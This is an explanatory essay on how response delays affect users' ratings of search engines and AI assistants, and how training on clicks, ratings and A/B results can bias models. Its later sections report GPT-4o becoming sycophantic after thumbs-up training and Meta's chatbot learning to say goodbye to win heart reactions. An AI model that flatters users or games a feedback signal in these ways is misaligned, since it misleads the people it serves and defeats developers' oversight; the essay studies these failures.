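The people whose results didn't improve over time had nothing to gain by waiting, but the interface didn't show this. Their average wait roughly doubled between the first task and the second, from 136 seconds to more than 260. Apparently they couldn't tell a useful wait from a useless one. If people using assistants can't either, their reactions could reward pointless delay as well as punish useful delay, depending on what they believe the assistant is doing.

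### What speed did to the results

According to Teevan and colleagues, search engines of the time took several shortcuts. They treated text as a "bag of words" to save computation, ignoring word order, so "dog bites man" matched the same pages as "man bites dog". They reused stored results from earlier searches. They also divided the index into tiers and searched only part of it for many queries, even though this could miss relevant pages.

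More time could have improved search results. Teevan and colleagues describe a method that sends extra queries to cover every aspect of a difficult question. On small sets of difficult queries, its precision (the share of results that are relevant) was 15 to 20 percent higher than a commercial engine's. The method's inventors estimated that a typical search would need 56 additional queries, though the engine could run most of them at the same time.

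Google also pressured other websites to be faster by making site speed a ranking signal. Engineers made all of these choices openly, knowing they were giving up some relevance for speed, and could revisit them when computers got faster.

For queries such as "ebay", where more than 75 percent of people clicked on the top block of links, Bing cut the page from ten ordinary results to four. Kohavi and colleagues report that in an A/B test with over 8 million users, the shorter pages loaded faster and abandonment didn't change significantly, so Bing released the change. When someone left the results page and then came back, Bing showed 14 results. This is a sensible way to save time because it gives fewer results to people who probably don't need more. Bing can also see when someone returns to the page, which suggests that their first attempt failed and that they need more results.

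The best-known story about speed in search is a poor guide to its effects. Users told Google they wanted 30 results per page rather than 10 or 20. When Google gave an experimental group 30, traffic and revenue from that group fell by 20 percent. Marissa Mayer, then at Google, blamed the delay, because the page with 30 results took 0.9 seconds to produce and the page with 10 took 0.4.

Delay probably explains only a small part of that loss. Kohavi and colleagues note that, at the rate Bing measured, a half-second delay would reduce revenue by about 3 percent. Google's own 400 ms delay had reduced searches by only 0.59 percent. Bing also lost revenue when it showed 20 results instead of 10, but it recovered the money by adding another ad, even though that slowed the page slightly more. The balance between ads and ordinary results seems to have mattered more than the wait. Linden (2009), in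 *new google study on speed in search*, reports Brutlag's suggestion that users may have waited longer than the extra half-second because browsers also take longer to display 30 results. But at Bing's rate, even a full second would reduce revenue by only 6 percent.

Mayer's test changed the content and the delay together, as tests comparing two AI models usually do. The obvious explanation, that users disliked the change in content, was mostly wrong. Someone who sees a slower, more thorough assistant lose an A/B test could easily make the same mistake and blame its thoroughness instead of its delay.

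The pressure for speed did not always prevail, even at Google, which had known for years how much harm a few hundred milliseconds of delay did. An internal Google comparison from about early 2017, later an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case, found that Bing's results reached mobile browsers about 300 ms sooner than Google's, partly because Google's servers had been getting slower over the previous two quarters. Users' improving connections had hidden much of that slowdown.

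### From clicks to training data

Recommender systems, which pick the videos, products or posts to show each user, also work under time limits. Large ones commonly rank items in stages. A fast model narrows millions of items to a few hundred, then a slower and more accurate model ranks them. An item that the fast model wrongly discards gets no clicks, so the clicks used to train the next model contain no evidence that anyone would have wanted it. A time limit could shape the training data this way even if users never noticed a delay.

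A separate problem with training on clicks is that people click on things before they know whether they are any good. YouTube began to favour watch time over clicks in 2012, because ranking by clicks promoted videos that people opened and soon abandoned. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's Office Online site, where a team judged a new page by clicks on its purchase links, as a stand-in for sales. Clicks per user fell by 64 percent, but the new page showed the price, and the people who still clicked were much more likely to buy. A system trained only on clicks would have learned to hide the price.

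The closest evidence on latency comes from Yahoo's search logs. In *Understanding and Leveraging the Impact of Response Latency on User Behaviour*, Bai, Arapakis and colleagues (2017) found that when two results pages had identical content, people were more likely to click on the one that arrived sooner. Search companies widely use clicks to train their ranking models, so some of their training data depends on how long users waited.

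This can make the ranking worse, depending on how the company uses the clicks. If a ranking model learns only from which of the ten results on a page a person chose, the delay mostly cancels out because a slow page delays all ten. But if the company compares whole pages, one type of page may take longer to produce because the engine searched more thoroughly. That page will get fewer clicks than a faster page of the same quality, and the model may learn that thorough pages are worse.

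On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, people's faster answers were also more likely to be accepted as the best, according to research that Teevan and colleagues cite. This may be because easy questions attract answers that are both quick and good. Even so, a model trained on these choices might learn to favour traits that quick answers share, such as brevity.

Bai and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a page would get any clicks, using latency as one of its inputs, and simulated a search engine that acted on the predictions. When a query was running late and the model predicted no click, the engine stopped processing it, which saved energy. An assistant designed this way would cut its reasoning short whenever the user seemed likely to leave.

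None of this work provides direct evidence that latency has biased a trained recommender. Bai and colleagues trained a model to predict clicks, not to choose what people see. A direct test would train one recommender on reactions to fast pages and another on reactions to slow ones, then compare what they recommend.

### From search engines to assistants

The percentages from these experiments don't transfer to AI assistants. People wait more than 17 seconds for reasoning models and still pay for them, although a wait that long would eliminate all of an assistant's revenue at Bing's rate of 0.6 percent lost per 100 ms. Even in search, the harm tapered as delays grew, and tolerance varied from under a second to about 10 seconds depending on the task and the device. Experiments with chatbots, which have used waits of many seconds, are a better guide to the size of the effect.

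The delays in these experiments did not improve the results. Google's users, for example, got the same results 400 ms later. When an assistant spends 30 seconds reasoning, some of that time may improve the answer. The effect of an extra second on a company's metrics is then any gain from a better answer minus the loss from the wait, and the search experiments measured only the loss.

There is some evidence that search metrics responded only weakly to changes in quality. When Bing removed some of its related-search suggestions in a test with over 10 million users, people clicked elsewhere and abandonment didn't change significantly. Kohavi and colleagues saw abandonment fall after major improvements in relevance, but by less than one might expect. If assistants' metrics also respond promptly to delay but only weakly to quality, A/B tests will favour speed more than users would if they could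 judge both.

This could be worse for assistants than for search engines, because bad search results are easier to spot. A person sees ten links, opens one, finds it useless and tries again within seconds. Bing therefore counted a click as successful if the user didn't come back for at least 30 seconds. An assistant gives one finished answer. If the tenant reads the quick answer about her deposit and closes the page, a measure like Bing's would record an early success.

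## How people rate assistants that make them wait

People sometimes rate a chatbot's answers higher when they have waited longer for them. Tan and colleagues found this in an experiment with 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Participants chatted with GPT-4o, then the default model in free ChatGPT. The researchers gave each person a single delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every reply, then released the text at a steady 25 tokens a second.

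About half of the participants did creation tasks, such as writing a slogan for a product aimed at teachers. The others did advice tasks, such as finding what was missing from a memo that compared a promotion with a new job. After three tasks, participants rated the assistant's responses on seven qualities, from 1 to 7. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 with the 2-second delay, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9. The usefulness rating at 20 seconds didn't differ significantly from either.

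The delay had no detectable effect on the other five ratings, which covered clarity, relevance, understanding, trust and whether the responses met expectations. It also didn't detectably affect how many prompts people wrote, how often they copied text or how frustrated they said they felt. The type of task mattered more, with people writing an average of 6.2 prompts for creation tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks.

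### Taking a pause for thought

The researchers asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. About 45 percent said it made little or no difference. Another 31 percent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and some of them expected a better answer as a result. Only 7 percent described frustration or anxiety. About 14 percent suspected a technical fault, including someone in the 20-second group who wondered whether the internet had cut out.

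GPT-4o had normally started its reply well before the delay ended, but the server was holding the text back, so those who thought the AI was using the time to think were wrong. A reasoning model does work during the wait, but the user sees much the same thing in both cases.

People also see a chatbot's displayed thinking as a sign of effort. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants who talked to an emotionally supportive chatbot felt that it was pausing to understand their needs. Those who talked to an expert chatbot described a more mechanical effort to produce a good suggestion, and expressed more trust in its advice.

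People don't always give an assistant this credit for being slow. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews earlier research with mixed results. People tend to think better of a poem or painting if they believe it took a long time to make. But they judge an algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate than its fast ones, apparently because they think predicting is easy for a machine. The tenant might take a 30-second pause as a sign of care when she asks about her lease, but as a malfunction when she asks for a synonym.

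Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might slow down responses on purpose, though they also warn that this could mislead users. Holding back a finished answer for seven seconds takes almost no computing, so a company could earn the higher ratings given to slow answers without the model doing any more work. Those ratings therefore don't necessarily create pressure for more reasoning.

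### What a paid session can't show

Participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment earned $4 for completing a session that typically took 25 minutes, which gave them a reason to stay that ordinary users don't have if they get tired of waiting. With five or six prompts each, people in the 20-second group waited only about 100 seconds longer in total than people in the 2-second group. The chat window also disabled its buttons until each response was complete, so nobody could show impatience by resubmitting or regenerating.

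The steady number of prompts is therefore weak evidence that people would tolerate such waits at home. Twelve people, seven of them in the 20-second group, described adapting their prompts to the delay, and one said they had tried to write fewer prompts because the delay annoyed them.

Participants gave ratings only once, at the end, so the ratings can't show whether the first long wait impressed them and the fifth annoyed them.

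The researchers also excluded 63 of the 309 people with valid records because their typical delay exceeded the intended one by more than 20 percent. That limit allowed 0.4 seconds of extra delay in the 2-second group and 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so it probably removed more people with slow connections from the faster group. Nothing suggests that the exclusions produced the result, but random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike.

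The effect is small, about a third of a point on a scale where most averages were around 6, and it appeared in two of the seven ratings. If delay had no effect, seven independent tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one false positive about 30 percent of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the thoughtfulness result (p = 0.007), but a more plausible one for the usefulness result (p = 0.028).

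### When silence sounds like trouble

Much shorter delays do harm in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to nine characters in virtual reality, such as a shop clerk, a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. A language model wrote the characters' lines live. Depending on the character, replies came after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds.

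When nothing filled the silence, people rated characters that took 6.5 seconds to reply as less competent and less engaging than those that took 1.5 seconds, and were less willing to talk to the slower ones again. At the end, 31 of the 54 people chose a character with the shortest delay as their favourite, and 33 chose one with the longest delay as their least favourite. If speed hadn't mattered, each number would have been about 18.

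Yet 6.5 seconds is shorter than the 9-second delay that raised ratings in the text experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that people expect a voice to keep the timing of human conversation. Speakers usually answer each other in under a second, and a silence of more than about four seconds suggests that the conversation has broken down. Someone waiting for text can look away or do something else. Five of Tan and colleagues' participants, all with the 9-second delay, said they had used the wait productively, for example to plan their next prompt or reread the instructions.

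The two experiments also gave people different things to compare. Everyone in the virtual reality experiment met both fast and slow characters, whereas each person in the text experiment experienced only one delay and may not have known that the assistant could be faster. A third of those who waited 9 seconds reported no delay, as did almost a fifth of those who waited 20. Ordinary users are somewhere in between, because they remember how fast their assistant was last week and may have tried a competitor. Similarly, people used to a fast search engine notice added delays more readily. In an A/B test, long-standing users who get a slower version can compare it with the one they had before.

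Maslych and colleagues also tried to make the wait more bearable. In some conversations, the character touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see..." while it prepared its reply. This made the slow characters seem quicker to respond, but people didn't rate them as significantly more competent or engaging. A spinning icon with a processing sound had no significant effect on any rating.

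### Experience and age

Lufthansa once slowed down its customer-service chatbot, Mildred, after customers complained that it replied unnaturally fast. Reactions like this may depend on how used people are to chatbots. In a laboratory in Karlsruhe, 202 students asked a chatbot to help them find a cheaper phone plan. It answered some students immediately and others after an average of 2.3 seconds. The students then rated their sense of human contact from 1 to 7.

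| Sense of human contact | Immediate replies | Delayed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used one before | 4.25 | 3.74 |
| Everyone | 3.71 | 3.76 |

The delay helped with newcomers and hurt with experienced users. These effects almost cancelled out, so a company that looked only at the overall average would conclude that the delay made no difference. Students' intention to use the chatbot again was also nearly the same overall, at 4.44 with immediate replies and 4.47 with delayed ones. Students who felt a greater sense of contact were more inclined to use it again, especially if they were newcomers.

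Anyone who uses an assistant for a week is no longer a newcomer in this sense. Any goodwill users feel because a delay seems human may therefore fade, although the experiment compared different people and didn't follow anyone over time.

The effect of a delay may also depend on the user's age. In *The effects of response time on older and young adults’ interaction experience* (Wang and Lo, 2025), 160 people in Taiwan chatted with companion chatbots on a messaging app for five days. The chatbots replied either almost immediately or after a random delay of 10 to 60 seconds. The delay lowered satisfaction from 4.11 to 3.29 out of 7 among people aged 18 to 23, but satisfaction among people aged 56 to 81 was higher with the delay, at 4.20 compared with 3.89.

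Wang and Lo conclude that older adults prefer delayed responses, but it is safer to conclude that they minded the delay less than younger people did. The older group's gain of 0.31 is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance, and their intention to keep using the chatbots was slightly lower with the delay. They may also have welcomed the time to read, because four chatbots with different personalities answered every message, and without a delay all four answers would have arrived almost at once.

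### Tasks and waiting cues

The same delay can also help or hurt depending on what the chatbot is doing. Kim, Shams and Kim (2025), in *From Seconds to Sentiments*, showed students videos of a customer chatting with a hotel's chatbot. In the first experiment, with 214 students, the customer booked a room. In the second, with 164, the customer complained about unexpected charges, and the chatbot replied either plainly or with sympathy. The table gives average ratings out of 7 for satisfaction with the booking and for willingness to use such a chatbot after the complaint.

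| Conversation | Immediate | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking, no typing indicator | 5.67 | 5.62 | 4.40 |
| Complaint, plain replies | 4.43 | 4.15 | 3.25 |
| Complaint, sympathetic replies | 4.44 | 5.80 | 5.13 |

During the booking, a 5-second delay made no significant difference, but a 20-second delay was clearly harmful. During the complaint, sympathy was much more effective after a 5-second delay than when it was immediate. Kim and colleagues suggest that instant sympathy seems insincere.

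In the booking task, animated typing dots removed most of the harm from waiting, raising satisfaction after a 20-second wait from 4.40 to 5.45. The processing icon in virtual reality had no such benefit, perhaps because people are used to seeing typing dots in chats with friends but not a spinning symbol above someone's head.

The students were watching someone else's conversation, so none of them were waiting for an answer they needed. Longer delays also made the video longer. The booking took 52 seconds with immediate replies and just over three minutes with 20-second delays, so the low ratings may partly reflect boredom.

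An explanation can partly substitute for a pause in raising users' trust. *Explaining the Wait* (Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass, 2024) analysed ratings from 194 people who watched videos of a chatbot answering questions about astronomy, a topic chosen to make the quality of the answers hard to judge. Viewers trusted the chatbot slightly less when it answered instantly than when it took a few seconds (5.58 compared with 5.91 out of 7), though this difference was significant only on a one-sided test. When the instant chatbot first announced that it was searching its knowledge base, trust rose to 6.04. A similar announcement made no significant difference to trust in the slower chatbot.

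The tenant, who can't easily check her answer either, may likewise judge it partly by how it arrives.

### The same words at two speeds

The strongest evidence that delivery affects people's judgments comes from compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can vote for the better one. Developers commonly use votes like these to rank models. The site's designers expected faster answers to have an advantage.

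In March 2026, the site began storing answers to save money. When someone asked a question that a model had recently answered, the site chose at random between replaying a stored answer and having the model write a new one. New answers appeared gradually and typically took 4.3 seconds to finish, while replays typically filled their side of the screen in 0.3 seconds.

Chen and colleagues found that when a replayed answer, which appeared instantly, competed with a new one and the visitor chose a winner, the replay won only 22 percent of the time. To rule out differences in wording, they also compared 265 texts that had appeared both instantly and gradually. These texts won 57 percent of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29 percent when they appeared instantly.

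Voters gave reasons that had nothing to do with speed. They were 12 percentage points more likely to call the same text superficial when it appeared at once, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Users who complain that an assistant has become shallow may be reacting partly to its speed, so their complaints aren't good evidence that its answers have changed.

The replays arrived sooner than new answers and also appeared as a finished block. Part of the penalty came from the contrast with an answer still being written alongside. But replays also got fewer thumbs-up when both answers were replays, so the contrast can't explain all of it. People may see more effort in text that appears gradually, or may find it easier to follow. Many of the questions were very simple, such as asking for the capital of France, though the penalty was larger for long answers than for short ones.

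When answers appeared gradually, slower ones didn't win detectably more votes. Chen and colleagues compared answers of the same length from the same model, some of which were slowed by busy servers. Across 324,029 conversations, they could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait.

This differs from Tan and colleagues' result, perhaps because the two teams measured different waits. Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word. At 25 tokens a second, a 300-token answer took another 12 seconds to appear, so their three groups would have waited 14, 21 and 32 seconds for the full answer. Chen and colleagues measured the time to the end of the answer, which also increases when the text comes out slowly. A pause before the first word can look like thinking, but text that appears in fits and starts looks more like a bad connection. The good and bad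 effects of waiting could also have cancelled out in the votes.

### Rating an answer and asking another question

Longer waits did make visitors less likely to ask a second question. Visitors asked one in about 22 percent of conversations, and each doubling of the wait for the first answer lowered that figure by 1.3 percentage points on average. Most of the drop came from the longest fifth of waits.

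Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record users' chats. Across almost 4.4 million replies, users were less likely to continue after congestion slowed a reply. The pattern held when the researchers compared replies from models used within the same hour, which makes it less likely that busy times simply attracted less persistent users.

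People who don't ask a follow-up question may still use the assistant again. Visitors to compar:IA, many of them in schools and universities, were trying out a free public service, and some would have come back the next day. But they were free to leave, unlike the people Tan and colleagues paid to finish.

Votes between two answers are a particularly poor measure of how much waiting bothers people. On compar:IA, neither answer appears until both models have begun, so a model that is slow to start delays both answers. The visitor then votes on which is better. If the wait annoys the visitor, neither answer loses votes for it, but the visitor may not ask anything else.

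Thumbs-up ratings have a different weakness, because they come only from people who stay long enough to give them. Suppose 100 people ask a question, and 20 give up before a slow answer arrives. If the remaining 80 all rate the answer and 60 of them like it, its approval rate is 75 percent, even though it satisfied only 60 of the original 100. The slow version could look better than a fast one that kept all 100 people and satisfied 70.

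### Which way users push

A wait can raise an assistant's rating and still make people more likely to leave. Whether users' reactions push a company towards faster or slower answers depends on which reactions it measures. If it measures how thoughtful people find the answers, a pause of several seconds may help. If it counts side-by-side votes, how fast an answer streams may make no difference. If it measures how often people continue a conversation, faster answers will tend to do better.

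Whether waiting raises or lowers ratings also depends on who the users are and what they are doing. The pressure to be fast is probably stronger for voice assistants than for text assistants, and stronger for assistants with many young, experienced users than for those with many newcomers. If a company pools everyone's feedback, opposite reactions from different groups can cancel out, as they did in Karlsruhe.

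Many waits are now longer than any in these experiments. At its maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra takes more than three minutes to start answering. Tan and colleagues' longest delay was 20 seconds, and Wang and Lo's was 60. Ratings for thoughtfulness stopped rising between 9 and 20 seconds, so there is little reason to expect a three-minute wait to raise them much further. People who choose the slowest setting may be more patient, though.

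Counting follow-up questions has the same weakness as counting searches, since a better answer can also reduce the number. On compar:IA, the answers compared were of similar length and came from the same model, so the wait probably caused the drop in questions. But if a model that reasons for longer tells the tenant about the exception on page nine, she doesn't need to ask about it, and a company that counts questions would mistake her satisfaction for a loss of interest.

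## Which usage data labs collect and train on

The time users spend waiting can influence a model only if the company uses their reactions to choose between models or to train one; recording the waits is not enough. Companies disclose something about what they record, how they choose between models, and what they train on. But a privacy policy that permits training on some data doesn't show that the company trained on it, and a company can measure something in an A/B test without rewarding it in training.

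### What companies record

By default, Claude Code sends Anthropic metrics on latency, reliability and usage patterns, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. The metrics contain no code, and users can turn them off. Anthropic doesn't mention training on them, and any company that runs an online service needs such records to notice when the service slows down.

OpenAI's privacy policy for Europe allows it to collect the date and time of each request, the features people use and the actions they take. OpenAI also runs the service that delivers the answers, so it could easily work out how long someone waited and what they did next.

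Ratings come with more context. If the tenant gives one of Claude's answers a thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. It may use the feedback to study user behaviour and train models, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

Claude Code also sometimes asks, "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic records only the rating, calls it a product satisfaction metric, and says it does not use the responses to train its models. A programmer annoyed by a slow session could therefore give it a bad rating without adding to the training data. The rating could still influence a product decision, such as which effort level to make the default.

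OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Anthropic trains on the chats of consumers who have turned on the setting that allows it, but by default it doesn't train generative models on what business customers send to Claude Code.

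Training on a conversation differs from training on the user's reaction to it. A transcript may not show how long the user waited, though some impatience ends up in the text. If a user waits 40 seconds for a reply and then types "just tell me yes or no", a model trained on the transcript without timing data could learn that the user wanted a short answer, but not that the wait had provoked the message.

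### What decides a release

OpenAI looks at usage patterns, among other things, in its A/B tests, but that term is very broad. The company is a little more specific in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It says it cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that it checks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

If labs measured an assistant by time spent, waiting for slow responses would count in its favour. Return visits don't have this problem, but delay may affect them. In Google's tests, people who had experienced a 400 ms delay continued to search less for weeks after it ended.

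Return visits also became a business target. In October 2025, OpenAI executives set a goal of raising ChatGPT's daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year, according to a New York Times report relayed by Gizmodo. In December, chief executive Sam Altman announced a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks. In his memo, he asked for "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), and for a faster ChatGPT, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Because speed was a declared goal, any quickening of ChatGPT's answers in the following months wouldn't be evidence of hidden pressure.

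GitHub, which Microsoft owns, openly uses latency to help decide which models to release. Its next edit suggestions feature predicts the change a programmer will want to make next and displays it in the editor. GitHub tries its most promising models on a small percentage of real requests. Before deciding which to release, it looks at how often programmers accept suggestions, how often they hide them, and how long the suggestions take.

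Nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the May 2025 model before one succeeded in November. The new model was faster, partly because GitHub had shortened its responses. Its acceptance rate was 26.5 percent higher than the old model's, and it showed 24.5 percent fewer suggestions. If the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept, they accepted about 4.5 percent fewer suggestions in total. That may well be an improvement, because unwanted suggestions are distracting, but it means a model can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions.

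GitHub uses programmers' reactions in A/B tests to help choose among finished models, but the reward in its reinforcement learning comes instead from a large reasoning model. This model grades each suggested edit against criteria that GitHub's engineers write and regularly revise. The engineers still have a strong reason to train fast models, because they know that latency counts in the A/B tests.

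Meta used engagement to judge the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, as Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe. People chat with these characters mainly for entertainment and company. Meta compared each new model with the current one for seven days, typically giving each to 10 percent of traffic. It measured two things:

breadth = the average share of periods in the test when a user engaged at all

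depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged at least once

Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch improved on the baseline, by up to 8.8 percent in engagement breadth and 19.4 percent in engagement depth. Nie and colleagues don't say which actions count as engagement. If a slow model made people give up on a character, the model's engagement scores would presumably fall, but a seven-day test might miss part of the effect, as it would have at Google.

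Other makers of companion apps have disclosed less. Nie and colleagues describe the methods behind Character.AI and Replika, two of the best-known, as opaque.

### How ratings made GPT-4o flatter people

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of user feedback changing a major assistant in a way its maker didn't want. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

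Adding a reward can change which answer scores highest even if the original reward stays in place. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the primary reward has 90 percent of the weight and predicted thumbs-up has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.72. If the primary reward has 70 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.71. The flattering answer scores higher whenever predicted thumbs-up has more than 20 percent of the weight. OpenAI hasn't published its actual reward weights.

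The A/B tests didn't reveal the problem because the users in them liked the model. Thumbs-up data had helped train the update and was also one of the measures used to test it, so a fault caused by users' ratings was likely to look like a success. OpenAI's other evaluations looked good too, but none of those it ran before deployment specifically tracked sycophancy. The company's head of model behaviour later admitted that it "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

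This episode concerned flattery, and OpenAI has never suggested that speed played a part. It shows that training on ratings can change a widely used model in ways its developers oppose, and that they can then decide to release it because of good A/B results. It doesn't show that users give lower ratings when they have to wait, and in the experiments on chatbots, moderate waits sometimes raised ratings.

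A fault caused by impatience might also last longer. Flattery is visible in the text, and OpenAI recognized the problem within days of the launch. If an update had made the assistant slightly more likely to miss exceptions in leases, few users would have had reason to complain that week.

OpenAI has since changed how it uses feedback, and wants to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. For GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. Training against shallow answers in the same way would require a grader that can detect when an answer has left something out.

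### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Meta has published a more detailed experiment of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes training the Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one.

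They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention, which they defined as being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day replies that got a heart was associated with 8 percent higher odds of retention, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. These correlations don't show that earning more hearts would make anyone stay.

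Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot, changing only how much weight they gave predicted hearts alongside the rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
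| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The extra goodbyes came from the timing of people's reactions. Users tended to leave a heart as they finished a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this pattern, and training produced a chatbot that said goodbye even when users weren't leaving. In one conversation, the aggressive version answered a series of unintelligible messages by repeatedly wishing the user well and signing off. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

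Meta's chatbot learned to keep saying goodbye, which nobody at Meta wanted and no user had asked for. It learned this from something about the circumstances in which people gave feedback. Latency is also such a circumstance, but Han and colleagues didn't study it.

Han and colleagues guarded against one way that latency could affect training. Before training, they made sure that the reward model's scores had little correlation with the length of a reply, and the finished versions wrote replies within about 2 percent of the baseline's length. A company that watches length this closely would notice if users' impatience were shortening its answers, but it might not notice if answers of the same length became less thorough. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

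The reward model also predicted A/B test results well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using it, together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to decide which models to release. A bias in people's reactions could then lead a lab to reject a model before any user had tried it.

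### Signals Meta wouldn't use as a reward

Nie and colleagues were warier of user signals when they trained Meta's characters. They built models to predict several reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within 10 minutes, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because training would exploit the predictions' biases.

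Users often skipped the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favoured wordy answers over questions. People also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, which explains Meta AI's goodbyes. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, so the model could score well by recognizing the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.

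Meta's main reward came instead from paid annotators, who compared pairs of replies. The team filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis. An annotator who reads two finished replies hasn't waited for either as a user would, so latency probably affects these comparisons much less than it affects reactions from the live product.

The user signals still entered training indirectly. For many real prompts, Meta generated several candidate replies, scored them, and trained the next model to imitate the best one if its score was high enough. Predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation helped rank the replies. Of the signals Meta tried, continuing is probably the most sensitive to latency, because longer waits made people less likely to continue on both compar:IA and WildChat. However, Meta's predictor received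 only the text of the conversation and the reply, not the waiting time.

### The router that learned from switching

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, which it continuously trained on "real signals", including when users switched models, how often they preferred the responses, and measured correctness. OpenAI later withdrew the router for most users.

A router could learn to avoid delays more directly than a chatbot could. A reward model whose only input is text can penalize slow answers only through some feature of their text. A router chooses between a fast model and a slow one, so if people dislike waiting, it can learn to pick the fast one.

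Suppose the router sends 100 questions like the tenant's to the reasoning model, and 15 people get tired of waiting and switch to the fast model. It sends another 100 similar questions to the fast model, and five people switch to the reasoning model because the answer looks weak. If the router treats each switch as a sign of a wrong choice, it will learn to send lease questions to the fast model. This could happen even if the fast model misses the exception twice as often, since most people who get its answer see no reason to switch.

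Measured correctness should counteract this where OpenAI can check the answers. Checking a sum is easy, but checking an answer about a lease would require someone who knows the law to read the document. The router could therefore learn to allow more time for mathematics than for advice.

Someone who switches from the fast model to the reasoning model wants more thought, and if most switches went that way, the router would learn to use the reasoning model more, not less. People also switch because they prefer one model's tone, or out of curiosity. OpenAI hasn't published how many switches went in each direction, how it interpreted them, or how much weight it gave them relative to correctness. The design creates a risk that impatient users will train the router to favor the fast model, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that happened.

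### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on its users' reactions faster than any other developer described here. Its coding agent, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains that simulated tasks can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer, so Cursor also trains on live sessions.

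Each cycle starts with real users working with the current version of Composer. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the responses into rewards. It then uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, which produces a new version. Engineers test that version, including on the company's own CursorBench, to check that it isn't significantly worse. If it passes, Cursor releases it and starts collecting responses again.

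The whole process takes about five hours. This speed helps because the feedback applies to the model Cursor is about to update, not an older one that behaves differently. At that rate, Cursor could release more than 30 versions in a week, so a slight bias in users' reactions could add up quickly, even if each update were too small to show up in the tests.

Cursor reported these A/B results for Composer 1.5:

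| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Latency had by far the largest percentage change. The fall is consistent with impatient programmers training the model to respond faster, but it can't be attributed to them, because Jackson and colleagues don't say that they rewarded speed, or what made the model faster. Composer may have reasoned less, made fewer unnecessary tool calls or written shorter edits. Cursor might also have penalized length on purpose, as it did with the later Composer 2.

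The other two results suggest that the extra speed didn't lower quality in ways programmers notice quickly. Most users responded within an hour of an edit, so a bug discovered a month later would probably not affect the reward.

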